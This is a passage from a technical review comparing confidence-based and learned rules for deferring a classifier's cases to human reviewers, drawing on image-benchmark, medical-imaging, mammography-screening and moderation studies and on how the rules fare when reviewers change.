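The third test used rare classes. Some CIFAR-100 classes had 500 training pictures each and the rest had 50, while the test set contained all classes equally. The larger network handled the rare classes better, and Diff-01 learned to send it those pictures. In Soen and colleagues' version, with 25 common classes and 10% of pictures deferred, Diff-01 reached 41.8% accuracy and deferring on confidence reached 40.7%, a difference of about 110 errors on a test set of 10,000 pictures. Jitkrittum and colleagues found little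 or no gain from the learned rules when the classes were balanced.

### Failures on medical images

Soen and colleagues also tested skin and tissue images, again with a network as the reviewer. The methods performed similarly on clean data. In one such comparison, on CIFAR-100 at 25% deferral, deferring on confidence scored 65.1%, four learned rules scored at most 0.3 points higher, and a fifth, trained with a two-stage surrogate loss, scored 0.7 points lower.

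Deferring on confidence failed badly on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in seven classes. The reviewer had learned from every image of melanoma and ordinary moles but only a fifth of the images in the other classes. The two-stage method also failed. Its accuracy with 25% of images deferred was 74.1%, below the 75.1% expected from random deferral.

The rules that worked on this dataset improved accuracy only slightly. The model alone was right on about 76.0% of images, and Diff-01 reached 76.5% when it deferred 20%, a gain of about 11 images on a test set of 2,005. The reviewer was a network of the same size as the model and had seen less data, so it was unlikely to add much. In this experiment, modelling the reviewer mostly prevented harm from bad referrals.

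Diff-01 then failed on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, where the reviewer specialised in three classes linked to tumours. The model alone was right on about 85.0% of images and the reviewer on about 83.2%. A rule that predicts the reviewer's confidence reached 87.1% accuracy by deferring 25% of images, but Diff-01 reached only 84.9%. It had evidently deferred images on which the reviewer was no better than the model.

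Soen and colleagues suggest that Diff-01 overfitted. If so, a shortage of images probably wasn't the cause, because the rule had 10,004 images to learn from on PathMNIST and only 1,003 on DermaMNIST, where it worked. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on having many images to prevent this kind of failure, and would have to compare the learned rule with confidence on separate cases before using it.

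On PathMNIST, the rule that succeeded and the version of the density-ratio rule that did well both relied on the reviewer's probabilities. A radiologist normally gives only an answer, so the designer would have fewer rules to choose from, one of which is Diff-01.

The reported margins of error also leave out variation from the choice of networks and test images. Soen and colleagues trained each deferral rule 11 times but used the same two networks and the same test images every time. With 2,005 skin images, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about one percentage point from the choice of images alone, which is larger than most of the differences between the successful rules.

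### Two recent comparisons with several reviewers

Bary and colleagues test a rule that uses the reviewers' records without training a deferral model. Conformal prediction first produces a set of possible classes for each case. If the set contains one class, the system usually keeps the case. If it contains several, the system sends the case to the reviewer who has been best at telling those classes apart. For example, if an image might be a melanoma or a mole, the system compares reviewers only on past cases where both the reviewer's answer and the correct answer were one of those two.

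Whether a case is deferred therefore depends on the model's uncertainty, and the records determine which reviewer gets it. The records also help set the error rate for the conformal sets. On CIFAR-10H, this rule was competitive with four learned methods. On skin images, it beat all of them with two of the three classifiers tested. It used 840 to 1,500 labels per reviewer, while the learned methods used 8,000 to 50,000. Bary and colleagues also found that learned methods became preferable on CIFAR-10 with enough labelled data.

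The way the reviewers were simulated may have put the learned methods at a disadvantage. The CIFAR-10 training images had no human labels, so Bary and colleagues generated labels from the rates at which people confuse one class with another. A simulated annotator who mistakes 5% of cats for dogs does so at random, as often on sharp pictures as on blurred ones, so a learned method can't discover from these labels that people struggle with blurred pictures of cats. The skin-image reviewers were fully synthetic, with accuracies from 14% to 80%.

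*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) reports that a learned policy clearly outperformed confidence-based deferral on CIFAR-10H, but the comparison is weak. The baseline keeps the classifier's answer when its confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise picks one of three reviewers at random. These reviewers were right only about 44% of the time after the experimenters added noise to the human answers. The baseline therefore defers a case when confidence is 0.48, even though a calibrated classifier would be right more often than a randomly chosen reviewer. A threshold near 0.44 and a sensible choice of reviewer might have closed part of the gap.

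### What a constructed reviewer leaves out

Most of the evidence against deferring on confidence alone comes from simulated specialists and from the experiments of Jitkrittum and colleagues and Soen and colleagues, which used no human reviewers. Non-human reviewers are useful for testing a theory because the experimenter knows exactly where they are strong, but they are less useful for predicting how much a hospital would gain.

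Simulated reviewers are more accurate on some classes than others, which suits learned rules that use the model's class probabilities. A radiologist's accuracy may depend instead on the quality of the film or on what the referral letter says, and class probabilities may contain little information about either.

The reviewers are also extremely specialized. The 4% dog specialist is about 40 points more accurate on dogs than on other pictures, and the simulated CIFAR-10 reviewer is 90 points more accurate on the classes it is good at than on the rest. Some professionals' accuracy may vary this much between kinds of case, for example when a film falls outside their training. But a hospital shouldn't assume such a difference without checking its records.

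A second network also has no information of its own, since it receives the same image as the first and has usually been trained on the same collection. The two may therefore make the same mistakes, including ones a person wouldn't make. The label-noise test depends on this, because random training labels had damaged both networks. A person who never learned from those labels could still recognise the pictures, and referring them on low confidence would then be correct. The rare-class test applies more easily to people, since a dermatologist may know a disease that has only 50 examples in the model's training data.

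The experiments still lack a real specialist whose individual record is long enough both to train a learned deferral rule and to test it against a tuned confidence threshold. The CIFAR-10H annotators were right on about 95% of images on average, so each made only about ten errors in 200 answers, which is too few to identify any but their most pronounced weaknesses.

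## How reviewers perform on the cases a model rejects

People tend to be less accurate on the cases where a model is least confident, but they are often still more accurate than the model. Their lead was large on small photographs and almost zero on wildlife images. Most of the measurements come from people who judged every case without a model's involvement, but two experiments found that people answer differently when they know a model has declined to answer.

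### Photographs that confuse the model

Liu and colleagues measured human accuracy at each level of model confidence on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Crowd annotators labeled the photographs and were right about 82% of the time. The 13 models were trained on the same annotation project's labels for other photographs and were right 84.5% to 90% of the time.

On the fitted line, human accuracy is about 75% where a model's confidence is 0.4, 77% at 0.6 and 79% at 0.8. The models' accuracy rose about nine times as steeply. If a model's confidence exactly matched its accuracy, these annotators would be more accurate than the model below a confidence of about 0.79 and less accurate above it. A confidence threshold works well when human accuracy rises this gently with model confidence.

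The crossing point depends on the reviewers. The CIFAR-10H annotators labeled about 95% of similar photographs correctly, so the crossing point would probably be above 0.9 if they were the reviewers.

In the same data, one standard network got 1,504 of the 10,000 photographs wrong. One set of human labels was right on 1,086 of those (72%), and on 84% of the photographs the network got right. Both were wrong on 418 photographs, compared with about 273 if their errors had been independent. The models had learned from human mistakes, which may have increased the overlap.

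A second model was much less useful on the network's errors. It was right on 90% of all photographs but only 49% of those the network got wrong. A less accurate person can therefore be a better reviewer than a more accurate model, which is a reason for caution about the deferral experiments that used a second network in place of a human.

When Liu and colleagues replaced low-confidence answers with human ones, accuracy rose by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Using another model's answers instead raised it by 1.1 to 2.4 points. For the standard network, the human answers added 5.1 points out of a possible 10.9. Gaining all 10.9 would require knowing in every case whether the network or the human was right, which no real deferral rule could be expected to do.

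Photographs that people found hard, as shown by slower answers or disagreement, were also hard for the models. This is compatible with human accuracy barely changing with model confidence. Suppose people find 50 of 1,000 photographs hard, and a model has low confidence on 200, including 40 of those 50. The model would then defer most of the photographs that people find hard, but 160 of the 200 it defers would be easy for people.

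Noise can make photographs hard for both people and models to classify. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, using images and AI recommendations that Steyvers and colleagues released in 2022. The AI gets some images wrong that look simple to people, and gets others right that people find extremely difficult. So a reviewer can do much better or much worse than the model on this task, depending on the image, but the description doesn't give the share of each kind of image or link them to the model's confidence.

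*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) also found that people were least consistent in which images they misclassified, and least likely to choose the same wrong label, when the distortion was most severe. If that holds for badly degraded X-rays, one radiologist's errors on them would do little to predict another's, and a rule learned from pooled records would be least reliable on films that the model is likely to defer.

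### Medical images read before any filtering

Raghu and colleagues compared doctors with a model on photographs that several doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy. They defined the doctors' error on a photograph as the share of grades that differed from the verdict doctors reached by discussion. They didn't report this error by level of model confidence, but their other figures narrow the range of values it could take.

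The model was wrong on 4% of all photographs but on none of the 35% where it was most certain, so its error rate on the other 65% was about 6.2%. If the doctors' overall error rate of 5.5% also held on those uncertain photographs, they would do slightly better than the model there. If all the doctors' errors were on those photographs, their error rate there would be about 8.5%, which is worse than the model's. The combined system's lower error rate doesn't show whether the doctors do better than the model on these photographs, because the doctors gave each deferred photograph more readings.

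Breast screening gives a clearer answer. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated deferral using past decisions from the German screening programme. The model decided the exams that it scored as very likely normal or very likely cancer, and the radiologists' recorded decisions applied to the rest. At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams, the results were:

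| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Model if confident, radiologist otherwise | 89.8% | 94.3% |

These figures also show how the radiologists compared with the model on the exams it would have deferred. The model alone used a single cutoff between the two that defined its confident decisions. It therefore gave the same answers as the combined system on every confident exam, and their results differed only on the deferred ones. On those exams, the radiologists found about 52 more cancers than the model for every 1,000 cancers in the full set, and raised about 30 fewer false alarms for every 1,000 normal exams.

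On the exams where it was confident, the model found about 26 more cancers per 1,000 than a single radiologist and raised about 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 normal exams. So each party did better on the exams that a confidence rule would give it. This is strong evidence for confidence-only deferral on this task, but the data included only cancers that at least one of two radiologists had found during screening, so cancers that both missed do not count against them.

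The simulation also assumed that radiologists would have made the same decisions if the model had already removed the exams it classified with high confidence. Leibig and colleagues acknowledge that only a prospective study could test this.

### A moderator who is always right

Research on content moderation often leaves out human error. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues trained models to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, then tested them on comments from those pages and on a million comments from news sites. Each model sent a fixed share of comments to a simulated moderator who was always right.

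One study of comment moderation measured "review efficiency", the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. Choosing comments by the model's uncertainty raised that share by more than 30 percentage points compared with choosing those the model rated most toxic, although the advantage reversed at high review rates. This shows that uncertainty is a good way to find the model's errors, but not that a person would correct them.

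If $\alpha$ is the share of comments reviewed and $RE$ the review efficiency, a perfect moderator raises accuracy by $\alpha \times RE$. For a moderator who is wrong on a share $e$ of the reviewed comments, the earlier formula for system accuracy gives

$$\text{gain in accuracy} = \alpha\,(RE - e).$$

For example, suppose the moderator reviews the 10% of comments that the model is least sure about, and the model would get 35% of them wrong. A perfect moderator adds 3.5 percentage points to system accuracy. One who is wrong on 20% of those comments adds 1.5 points, and one who is wrong on 35% adds nothing.

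Reviewers could well make many errors on these comments. Kivlichan and colleagues note that people label the same comment differently depending on how they understand it or the guidelines. The model may be unsure about the same comments that people label differently, as with the hate speech data described earlier. The researchers leave tests with real moderators for future work, partly because the difficulty of rating a comment can depend on its text in unexpected ways.

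### Telling people that the model deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested what happens when people know that a model has deferred. They asked 198 online participants to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. A rule based on the model's score had deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 images. The model was right on 57.7% of the deferred images and 97.8% of the others.

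Each participant saw 80 deferred images, 20 with each of four kinds of message. The message could state that the model had deferred, give the model's prediction, do both or do neither. The experimenters chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half. They reported accuracy for two of the four conditions, and their averages imply the other two:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
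|---|---|---|
| **Deferral not mentioned** | 58.4% | about 56% |
| **Deferral mentioned** | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling participants that the model had deferred, without showing them its prediction, raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants concluded the images were hard and concentrated more, but the researchers did not record how long participants took. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, averaged over both kinds of deferral message.

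The prediction did harm because people followed it more when it was wrong. When the message gave only the prediction, people's accuracy rose by 5.1 points on images the model got right and fell by 8.7 points on images it got wrong. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so the prediction could improve their accuracy less. They also followed it more often when they were unsure of their own answer.

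Whether showing the prediction is harmful therefore depends on how often the model is right. With effects of this size, showing the prediction would help if the model were right on more than about 63% of the deferred images. The model was right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred images, and at that rate the loss would be less than one point. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the direction of either effect to hold on every dataset.

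Reviewers' accuracy on the deferred images matters as much as the effect of the messages. In the data that the experimenters used to choose the deferral rule, individual volunteers were right on about 96% of images. When the experiment's participants saw no message, they were right on 58.4% of the deferred images. The choice of images explains part of this gap, and the difference in people may explain another part. Still, a designer who assumed 96% accuracy on the deferred images would have greatly overestimated how well the participants did.

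Participants were right on 66.3% of the images that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Given the model's actual success rate on deferred images, participants would be right on about 60% of them and the model on 58%. If the participants had reviewed all 1,297 images, they would have corrected only about 25 more errors than they introduced. Deferral gained almost nothing because the participants and the model had trouble with the same images.

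### Clinicians whose AI tool withholds advice

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how 259 clinicians in the United States responded when a model declined to answer. The clinicians decided every case themselves, and the model only gave or withheld advice, so the study did not test a system in which the model decides some cases alone.

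Each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing, and chose treatments. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the experimenters randomly assigned clinicians either to see all the model's predictions or to see some replaced by a statement that the model deferred to the clinician.

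The experimenters used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and the model was right on only about 10% of them. A rule based on confidence could not pick out wrong predictions so reliably. These are the results for treatment decisions on the conditions where the prediction was, or would have been, withheld:

| | No AI | Poor predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
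| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed less than half of the loss in accuracy. The remaining difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real loss. Unneeded treatment returned to about its original level, but missed treatment remained significantly more common than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues say that, for these patients, missing a needed treatment may be worse than giving an unneeded one.

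Clinicians may have taken the model's deferral on a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had to confirm, after the three cases without AI and before seeing any predictions, that the model could defer whether its prediction leaned toward or against the condition. They also saw the model's predictions for the patient's other possible conditions, which may have drawn attention away from the deferred one. Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference properly.

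Every clinician saw the cases without AI first, which weakens the comparison with no AI because tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could have contributed to the change. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because assignment to them was random. In that comparison, withholding the predictions was associated with higher accuracy and less unneeded treatment, while missed treatment was about equally common.

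In the wildlife experiment, a deferral message made people more accurate. Clinicians missed more treatments when they saw similar messages than when they had no AI. The clinicians answered three linked questions about each patient and saw predictions for some of them, while the wildlife participants answered only one question per image. A hospital therefore can't assume that a deferral message will help, or that it will have no effect.

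### Breast screening in practice

The largest field study of confidence-based triage in breast screening is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every exam, whatever the model's score, so PRAIM studied support for radiologists rather than deferral.

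The model tagged 56.7% of exams as normal because it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. It classified about 1.5% as suspicious with high confidence, and the software displayed an alert if a radiologist judged one of these normal. The software gave no advice on the rest, which are the exams a deferral system would send to radiologists.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures cover the whole screening process. Eisemann and colleagues do not report how accurate radiologists were on the exams where the AI gave no advice, or whether the AI changed their accuracy on those exams.

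Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts after judging an exam normal and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Researchers will need longer follow-up to learn how many of the rejected alerts were for real cancers.

The model's tags affected how radiologists worked. They chose for each exam whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some preferred to read the tagged exams in the AI software and the others in their usual software. As a result, 59.4% of exams in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the other group. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists read each exam, and several checks gave similar results, but the study was not randomised.

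Radiologists also spent less time on exams tagged normal, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for exams without advice. The tagged exams were probably easier, and the study had no reading times without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the tag from the exams' difficulty.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. Cancer detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. But this calculation assumes radiologists would have made the same decisions on the remaining exams.

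That assumption may fail because the mix of exams would be very different. Across the study, radiologists found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women. Among exams without a normal tag, the figure was 14.2. Radiologists who read only those exams would see cancer more than twice as often, without a long run of easy exams in between. They might become more alert, more tired or quicker to recall women, but PRAIM did not test which of these would happen.

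### What this means for the two rules

Both rules can fail if they rely on the reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of all films, and a model is right on 75% of the films it would defer. A hospital using the 90% figure would expect deferral to raise accuracy on the deferred films by 15 points, but if the radiologist is right on only 70% of them, deferral lowers accuracy by 5 points.

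Learned deferral can correct for a harder mix of cases if the records include enough hard cases and the inputs identify them. It estimates the reviewer's accuracy on each kind of case, so the estimates need not change when some kinds become more common. A hospital that uses a confidence rule can make the simpler correction described earlier, using the radiologist's accuracy at each level of confidence.

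Neither correction accounts for people changing their behaviour. If a deferral message made a radiologist 3 points more accurate on every film, the order in which films should go to the radiologist would stay the same, and only the cutoff would need to change. But if radiologists began to miss more disease on deferred films, their accuracy would fall on films that show disease and might rise on films that don't. A rule learned from older records could then send them the wrong films. A confidence rule doesn't use those records to rank films, so its order wouldn't change, but that order might no longer be the best one.

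The benchmark comparisons use answers from people who didn't know that a model had deferred, so they don't show which rule's results would worsen more when reviewers do know. A hospital can find out by having radiologists read deferred films in the planned workflow, with the messages they would see in practice, and checking their answers against reliable diagnoses. It should count missed disease and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy can stay the same while one rises and the other falls.

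## What must be redone when the reviewer changes

When one radiologist replaces another, a hospital that defers on confidence alone can keep its classifier and the order in which films go to review, because neither depends on who reads them. Only the threshold may need to change. With learned deferral, the order may be wrong for the new radiologist. If the hospital trained its classifier jointly with the deferral rule, the classifier may be a poor fit too.

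### Resetting the threshold

If staffing determines the deferral rate, the threshold can stay the same when a new radiologist reads as many films as the old one. If she reads fewer, the hospital can reset the threshold using only the model's scores. It should still check that she does better than the model on the films she receives.

If the hospital sets the threshold from the price of a reading, it has to recalculate it for the new reviewer, since Chow's threshold is 1 minus the sum of her error rate and the cost of her time per film. Suppose she is as accurate as her predecessor but takes twice as long, so that a reading costs 0.10 times as much as an error instead of 0.05. The threshold then falls by 0.05, and the hospital sends her fewer films.

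A small labelled sample is enough to estimate the new reviewer's error rate for setting the threshold. If she is right on 85% of films, an estimate from 100 films has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so the threshold could easily be off by that much. But an error of that size only misroutes films on which she and the model are almost equally accurate. If reviews are free and 500 of 10,000 films fall between the estimated and correct thresholds, it causes at most 18 extra errors, or a loss of 0.18 percentage points in system accuracy. The sample should consist of films with model confidence near the threshold, because her accuracy on easy films is a poor guide to her accuracy on those.

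### Swapping the four radiologists

The four radiologists described earlier, who each get 85% of all films right, show what happens to a learned rule. The rule fitted to the specialist defers the third group, on which the model is right 70% of the time. Suppose the specialist leaves and the hospital goes on using that rule:

| Who reads the deferred films | Confidence-only | Rule fitted to the specialist |
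|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 76.75% | 83.25% |
| Even | 83.75% | 80% |
| Gently tracking | 80% | 78.75% |
| Shared blind spot | 76.25% | 80% |

The even radiologist raises accuracy by 15 points on the third group but would have raised it by 30 points on the least confident one, so the old rule loses 3.75 points of system accuracy compared with confidence. With the gently tracking radiologist, it loses 1.25 points. With the radiologist who shares the model's blind spot, it gains 3.75 points, even though it was not fitted to her, because she is also more useful on the third group.

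Confidence-only deferral sends the same films to every reviewer, but its accuracy still varies, from 76.25% to 83.75% in this example. The specialist's rule varies less, from 78.75% to 83.25%, and has a higher average. Ignoring the reviewer keeps a hospital from relying on outdated records, but it doesn't guarantee a better result than using them.

An outdated rule can also be worth keeping if the specialist still reads some of the deferred films. The specialist's rule does 6.5 points better than confidence alone when she reads and 3.75 points worse when the even radiologist does. If the hospital can't switch rules between shifts, her rule is better overall as long as she reads more than about 37% of the deferred films.

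The risk is greater when the rule depends on something other than confidence. The fifth radiologist in the earlier example got every adult film right and 70% of children's films. With her, a rule that used age reached 85.6% accuracy, while confidence alone reached 83.75%. If her replacement has the opposite strengths, the age rule still sends him the adult films, which he is bad at, and system accuracy falls to 78.1%. Confidence alone still gives 83.75%, so a hospital that kept the rule built for the first radiologist would go from 1.9 points above confidence to 5.6 points below it.

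### Classifiers trained around a reviewer

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, argue that joint training makes a system brittle, because the classifier may do badly on the cases it usually defers. Their example is a team of fraud analysts who check a small share of online purchases. If the analysts are temporarily unavailable, the classifier has to assess purchases it never properly learned to judge.

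Suppose joint training with the specialist lowers the classifier's accuracy on the third group from 70% to 50% and raises it on the fourth from 55% to 60%. With the specialist reading the third group, system accuracy rises from 83.25% to 84.5%. With no radiologist available, it is 72.5%, compared with 76.25% for the ordinary classifier. With the even radiologist, the hospital's best possible accuracy is 81.25%, compared with 83.75% with the ordinary classifier. A new deferral rule can't recover those 2.5 points, because joint training made the classifier itself less accurate on the third group.

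Refitting is also difficult because, as Leitão and colleagues point out, a deferral system doesn't produce the records needed to update it. The analysts see mostly the purchases on which the model is unsure. Mozannar and Sontag's method of predicting the missing human answers can fail here, since the purchases with answers differ from those without. If an analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent, so the company can't tell whether the analyst was right. Missing answers are less of a problem for resetting a confidence threshold, which needs answers mainly near the threshold, but the unknown outcomes of declined purchases are just as much of a problem.

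When a system has several reviewers, the classes and the reviewers share one softmax in the usual joint loss. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that adding reviewers therefore changes what the classifier learns. If a class has a true probability of 0.90 and one reviewer is right 80% of the time, the best score for the class is 0.90/1.80, or 0.50. With four identical reviewers it falls to 0.90/4.20, or 0.21, although the right decision is the same. Cases that many reviewers get right also have more influence on training. If six of eight reviewers are right, the case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training.

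Montreuil and colleagues instead give the classes one softmax and each reviewer a separate output between 0 and 1, which estimates that reviewer's chance of being right. The system compares the highest class probability with the highest reviewer output. A hospital could in principle add an output for a new radiologist without retraining the rest, provided it froze the layers that the outputs share, but it would still need her answers to train the new output.

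### Choosing a reviewer with a conformal set

The rule of Bary and colleagues, described earlier, defers a case when its conformal set $S$ has several classes. It then scores each reviewer on past cases:

$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{\text{cases in which answer and truth agree and lie in } S}{\text{cases in which answer and truth both lie in } S}.$$

The reviewer with the highest score decides. The simplest kind of conformal set can also be empty, when no class is probable enough to be included. The case then goes to the reviewer with the best overall accuracy.

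The rule's advantage is that it chooses among several reviewers. With only one on duty, it becomes confidence-only deferral with the size of the set as its score, so it would send the specialist in the four-radiologist example the wrong films, as any confidence threshold does.

These are the accuracies for three classifiers on photographs (CIFAR-10H) and skin images (HAM10000), with the share of cases deferred in brackets. "Best learned" is the most accurate of four learned methods on each row:

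| Data and classifier | Model alone | Best single reviewer | Conformal rule | Best learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-18 | 91.7% | 99.0% | 99.2% (49%) | 99.6% (100%) |
| Photographs, VGG-11 | 91.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% (61%) | 99.6% (100%) |
| Photographs, DenseNet-161 | 93.2% | 99.0% | 99.3% (64%) | 99.6% (100%) |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 80.6% | 89.6% (39%) | 89.2% (15%) |
| Skin, VGG-11 | 81.7% | 80.6% | 90.0% (37%) | 90.2% (12%) |
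| Skin, DenseNet-161 | 83.9% | 80.6% | 90.8% (32%) | 90.2% (7%) |

On the photographs, the learned methods deferred every image to a human, so they had learned whom to ask but not when to ask. The conformal rule was almost as accurate with about half to two thirds of the human work. On skin images, the learned methods needed far fewer reviews, partly because their extra training had improved the classifier.

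A rough calculation shows how much the choice of reviewer matters. The average annotator was right on 94.9% of the photographs. If the ResNet-18 system had sent the 49% it deferred to annotators at random, and they had been as accurate on those photographs as on the rest, they would have misclassified 2.5% of all photographs, so system accuracy would have been at most 97.5%. Deferring to random annotators would still have been much better than using the model alone, but choosing the right person added at least 1.7 points.

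Weak reviewers can be useful under this scheme if their strengths differ. In the skin test, none of the simulated reviewers was better than the model overall, but the system was still 7 to 8 points more accurate than the model alone. Real dermatologists with similar training would probably differ less from one another, so the gain would shrink.

The skin test had only 140 answers per reviewer for computing the scores, or 20 for each of the seven classes, so a set of two classes leaves at most 40 relevant answers. For a reviewer who is right on 80% of them, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the system will often pick the worse of two similar reviewers. Ties are also frequent, and Bary and colleagues suggest breaking them by overall accuracy or by cost.

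On the photographs, Bary and colleagues estimate that the strongest learned method needs about 11,400 to 17,700 answers per reviewer to beat the conformal rule reliably if it starts from a trained classifier, and 17,200 to 25,900 if it starts from scratch. The conformal rule used 1,500. Their headline saving of up to 91.3% is relative to the version that starts from scratch. Relative to the other version, the saving is about 87%.

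The score leaves out every case in which the reviewer's answer was outside the set, and this flaw matters for new reviewers. Suppose a dermatologist sees 20 melanomas and 20 moles. She identifies all the moles and four of the melanomas correctly, but labels the other 16 melanomas as some third condition. Her score for telling melanomas from moles is 24 out of 24. A colleague who is right on 36 of the 40 and confuses melanoma with mole on the other four scores only 90%, so the system would choose the dermatologist who misses most melanomas. Requiring reviewers to choose from the set, or counting answers outside it as errors, would prevent this.

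Bary and colleagues say that a hospital can add or remove reviewers by supplying only their records. That is true of choosing the reviewer, but the number of cases the system defers also depends on the error rate of the conformal sets, which they tuned with another 700 answers per reviewer. If a much weaker team takes over, the system will defer too often at the old setting. A small labelled sample can fix this, as it can for the threshold.

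### Judging a new reviewer from a few examples

*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra et al., 2024) trains a deferral rule that takes two inputs, the case and a short record of the reviewer's past answers. One network turns each past answer into a list of numbers and averages the lists into a profile. A second network uses the profile and the case to decide whether to defer. Both networks learn from many reviewers, so the system can respond to a new profile. A new radiologist could provide her record by reading some old films with known diagnoses before her first shift.

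They compare the new rule with one learned for the average reviewer. In a small simulation, the model identifies two of three clusters of cases perfectly but can only guess on the third cluster, and the three possible reviewers are right on 1%, 80% and 95% of all cases. The average rule makes the same decisions for every reviewer, so it defers too much to the worst and too little to the best. The new rule never defers to the worst reviewer and sends the whole third cluster to the best. But each reviewer is equally accurate on all three clusters, so a confidence threshold based on the same 60 examples would make the same decisions as the new rule.

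Their image tests are closer to the case of a specialist reviewer, since each simulated reviewer was perfect on one or a few classes and less accurate on the rest. The record contained 50 answers for photographs and traffic signs and 140 for skin images. The more the reviewers differed, the more using the record improved system accuracy. Half of the reviewers in the final test were new. The main comparison was again with the average rule, so these results don't show how much the method improves on deferring by confidence alone.

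About five examples of each class are enough only because the simulated differences in accuracy are so large. At the most diverse setting for photographs, a reviewer is right on 100% of one class and 19% of the others, so the strong class is easy to spot. A reviewer who is right on 95% of one class and 85% of another will get all five examples right 77% of the time in the first and 44% of the time in the second, so five examples are weak evidence about either class.

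A refinement gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one. Tailor and colleagues tested it with reviewers who made no errors on some narrow kinds of image within a broader class. It improved accuracy even though the labels named only the broad class. A method like this could detect that a radiologist is better on adults than on children, even when the diagnosis is the same.

The first training run still needs answers from a population of reviewers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number of answers needed by using a few real ones to predict whether each reviewer would be right on the other images, then training on those predictions. Errors in the predictions will carry over into the deferral rule.

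Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, found that the profiles of Tailor and colleagues work less well for reviewers unlike those in training. They replace the learned profile with an explicit estimate for each class. If a reviewer got $t$ of $n$ examples of a class right, the estimate is

$$\frac{t+1}{n+2}.$$

A reviewer who gets four out of five examples right receives an estimate of 0.71, and one with no examples receives 0.50. The system also records how uncertain each estimate is. A hospital that knows a dermatologist's specialty can start from a higher figure. If it counts her as already right on eight of eight melanomas, getting four out of five new ones right gives an estimate of 0.87. For reviewers with unfamiliar strengths, Strong and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 28% over earlier methods.

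*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, a 2026 paper, explains why the older profiles can fail. If every strong reviewer in training happened to be good at melanoma, a network can learn to defer melanomas instead of learning to compare the reviewer with the model. The remedy is to hide the class names from the network. It receives, for example, the model's confidence in its first choice (0.55) and the reviewer's estimated skill on that class (0.90), so it treats a specialist in a rare condition like any other specialist. The method did better than alternatives on medical images and on ImageNet-16H with real human annotators, and the gains were larger for unfamiliar reviewers.

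This simple profile contains only one level of skill per class, so it can't show that a radiologist is better on adults. It would also miss the specialist's strengths in the four-radiologist example if she were right on 85% of films with pneumonia and 85% of films without, because those strengths depend on how hard the film is for the model.

### Learning while reviewers come and go

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* drops the separate step of collecting records. The system keeps a score for each diagnosis and each reviewer, ignores reviewers who are off duty, and usually takes the option with the highest score. It then learns only whether that option was right, so it sometimes picks an option at random to find out about the others.

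These random choices would be hard to accept in a hospital. One schedule in the paper makes 10% of decisions at random after 1,000 cases. With two possible diagnoses and three radiologists, two of the five options are diagnoses, so 4% of patients would get a diagnosis chosen without using the film. A hospital could restrict the random choices to the radiologists, but it would have to check how that affects the guarantee.

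The guarantee limits how much more the system loses per case than the best single rule chosen in hindsight. Under the paper's assumptions, this limit shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases. Halving it therefore takes eight times as many cases, which is slow if radiologists change every few months.

In the CIFAR-10H comparison described earlier, where the reviewers didn't change, the learned system was right on 65.2% of images and the confidence baseline on 61.5%. The learned system used much more human work, deferring about 95% of images compared with about 55% for the baseline. Its advantage came from picking better reviewers, who were right on about 68% of the images they received, compared with 40% for the reviewers the baseline picked at random.

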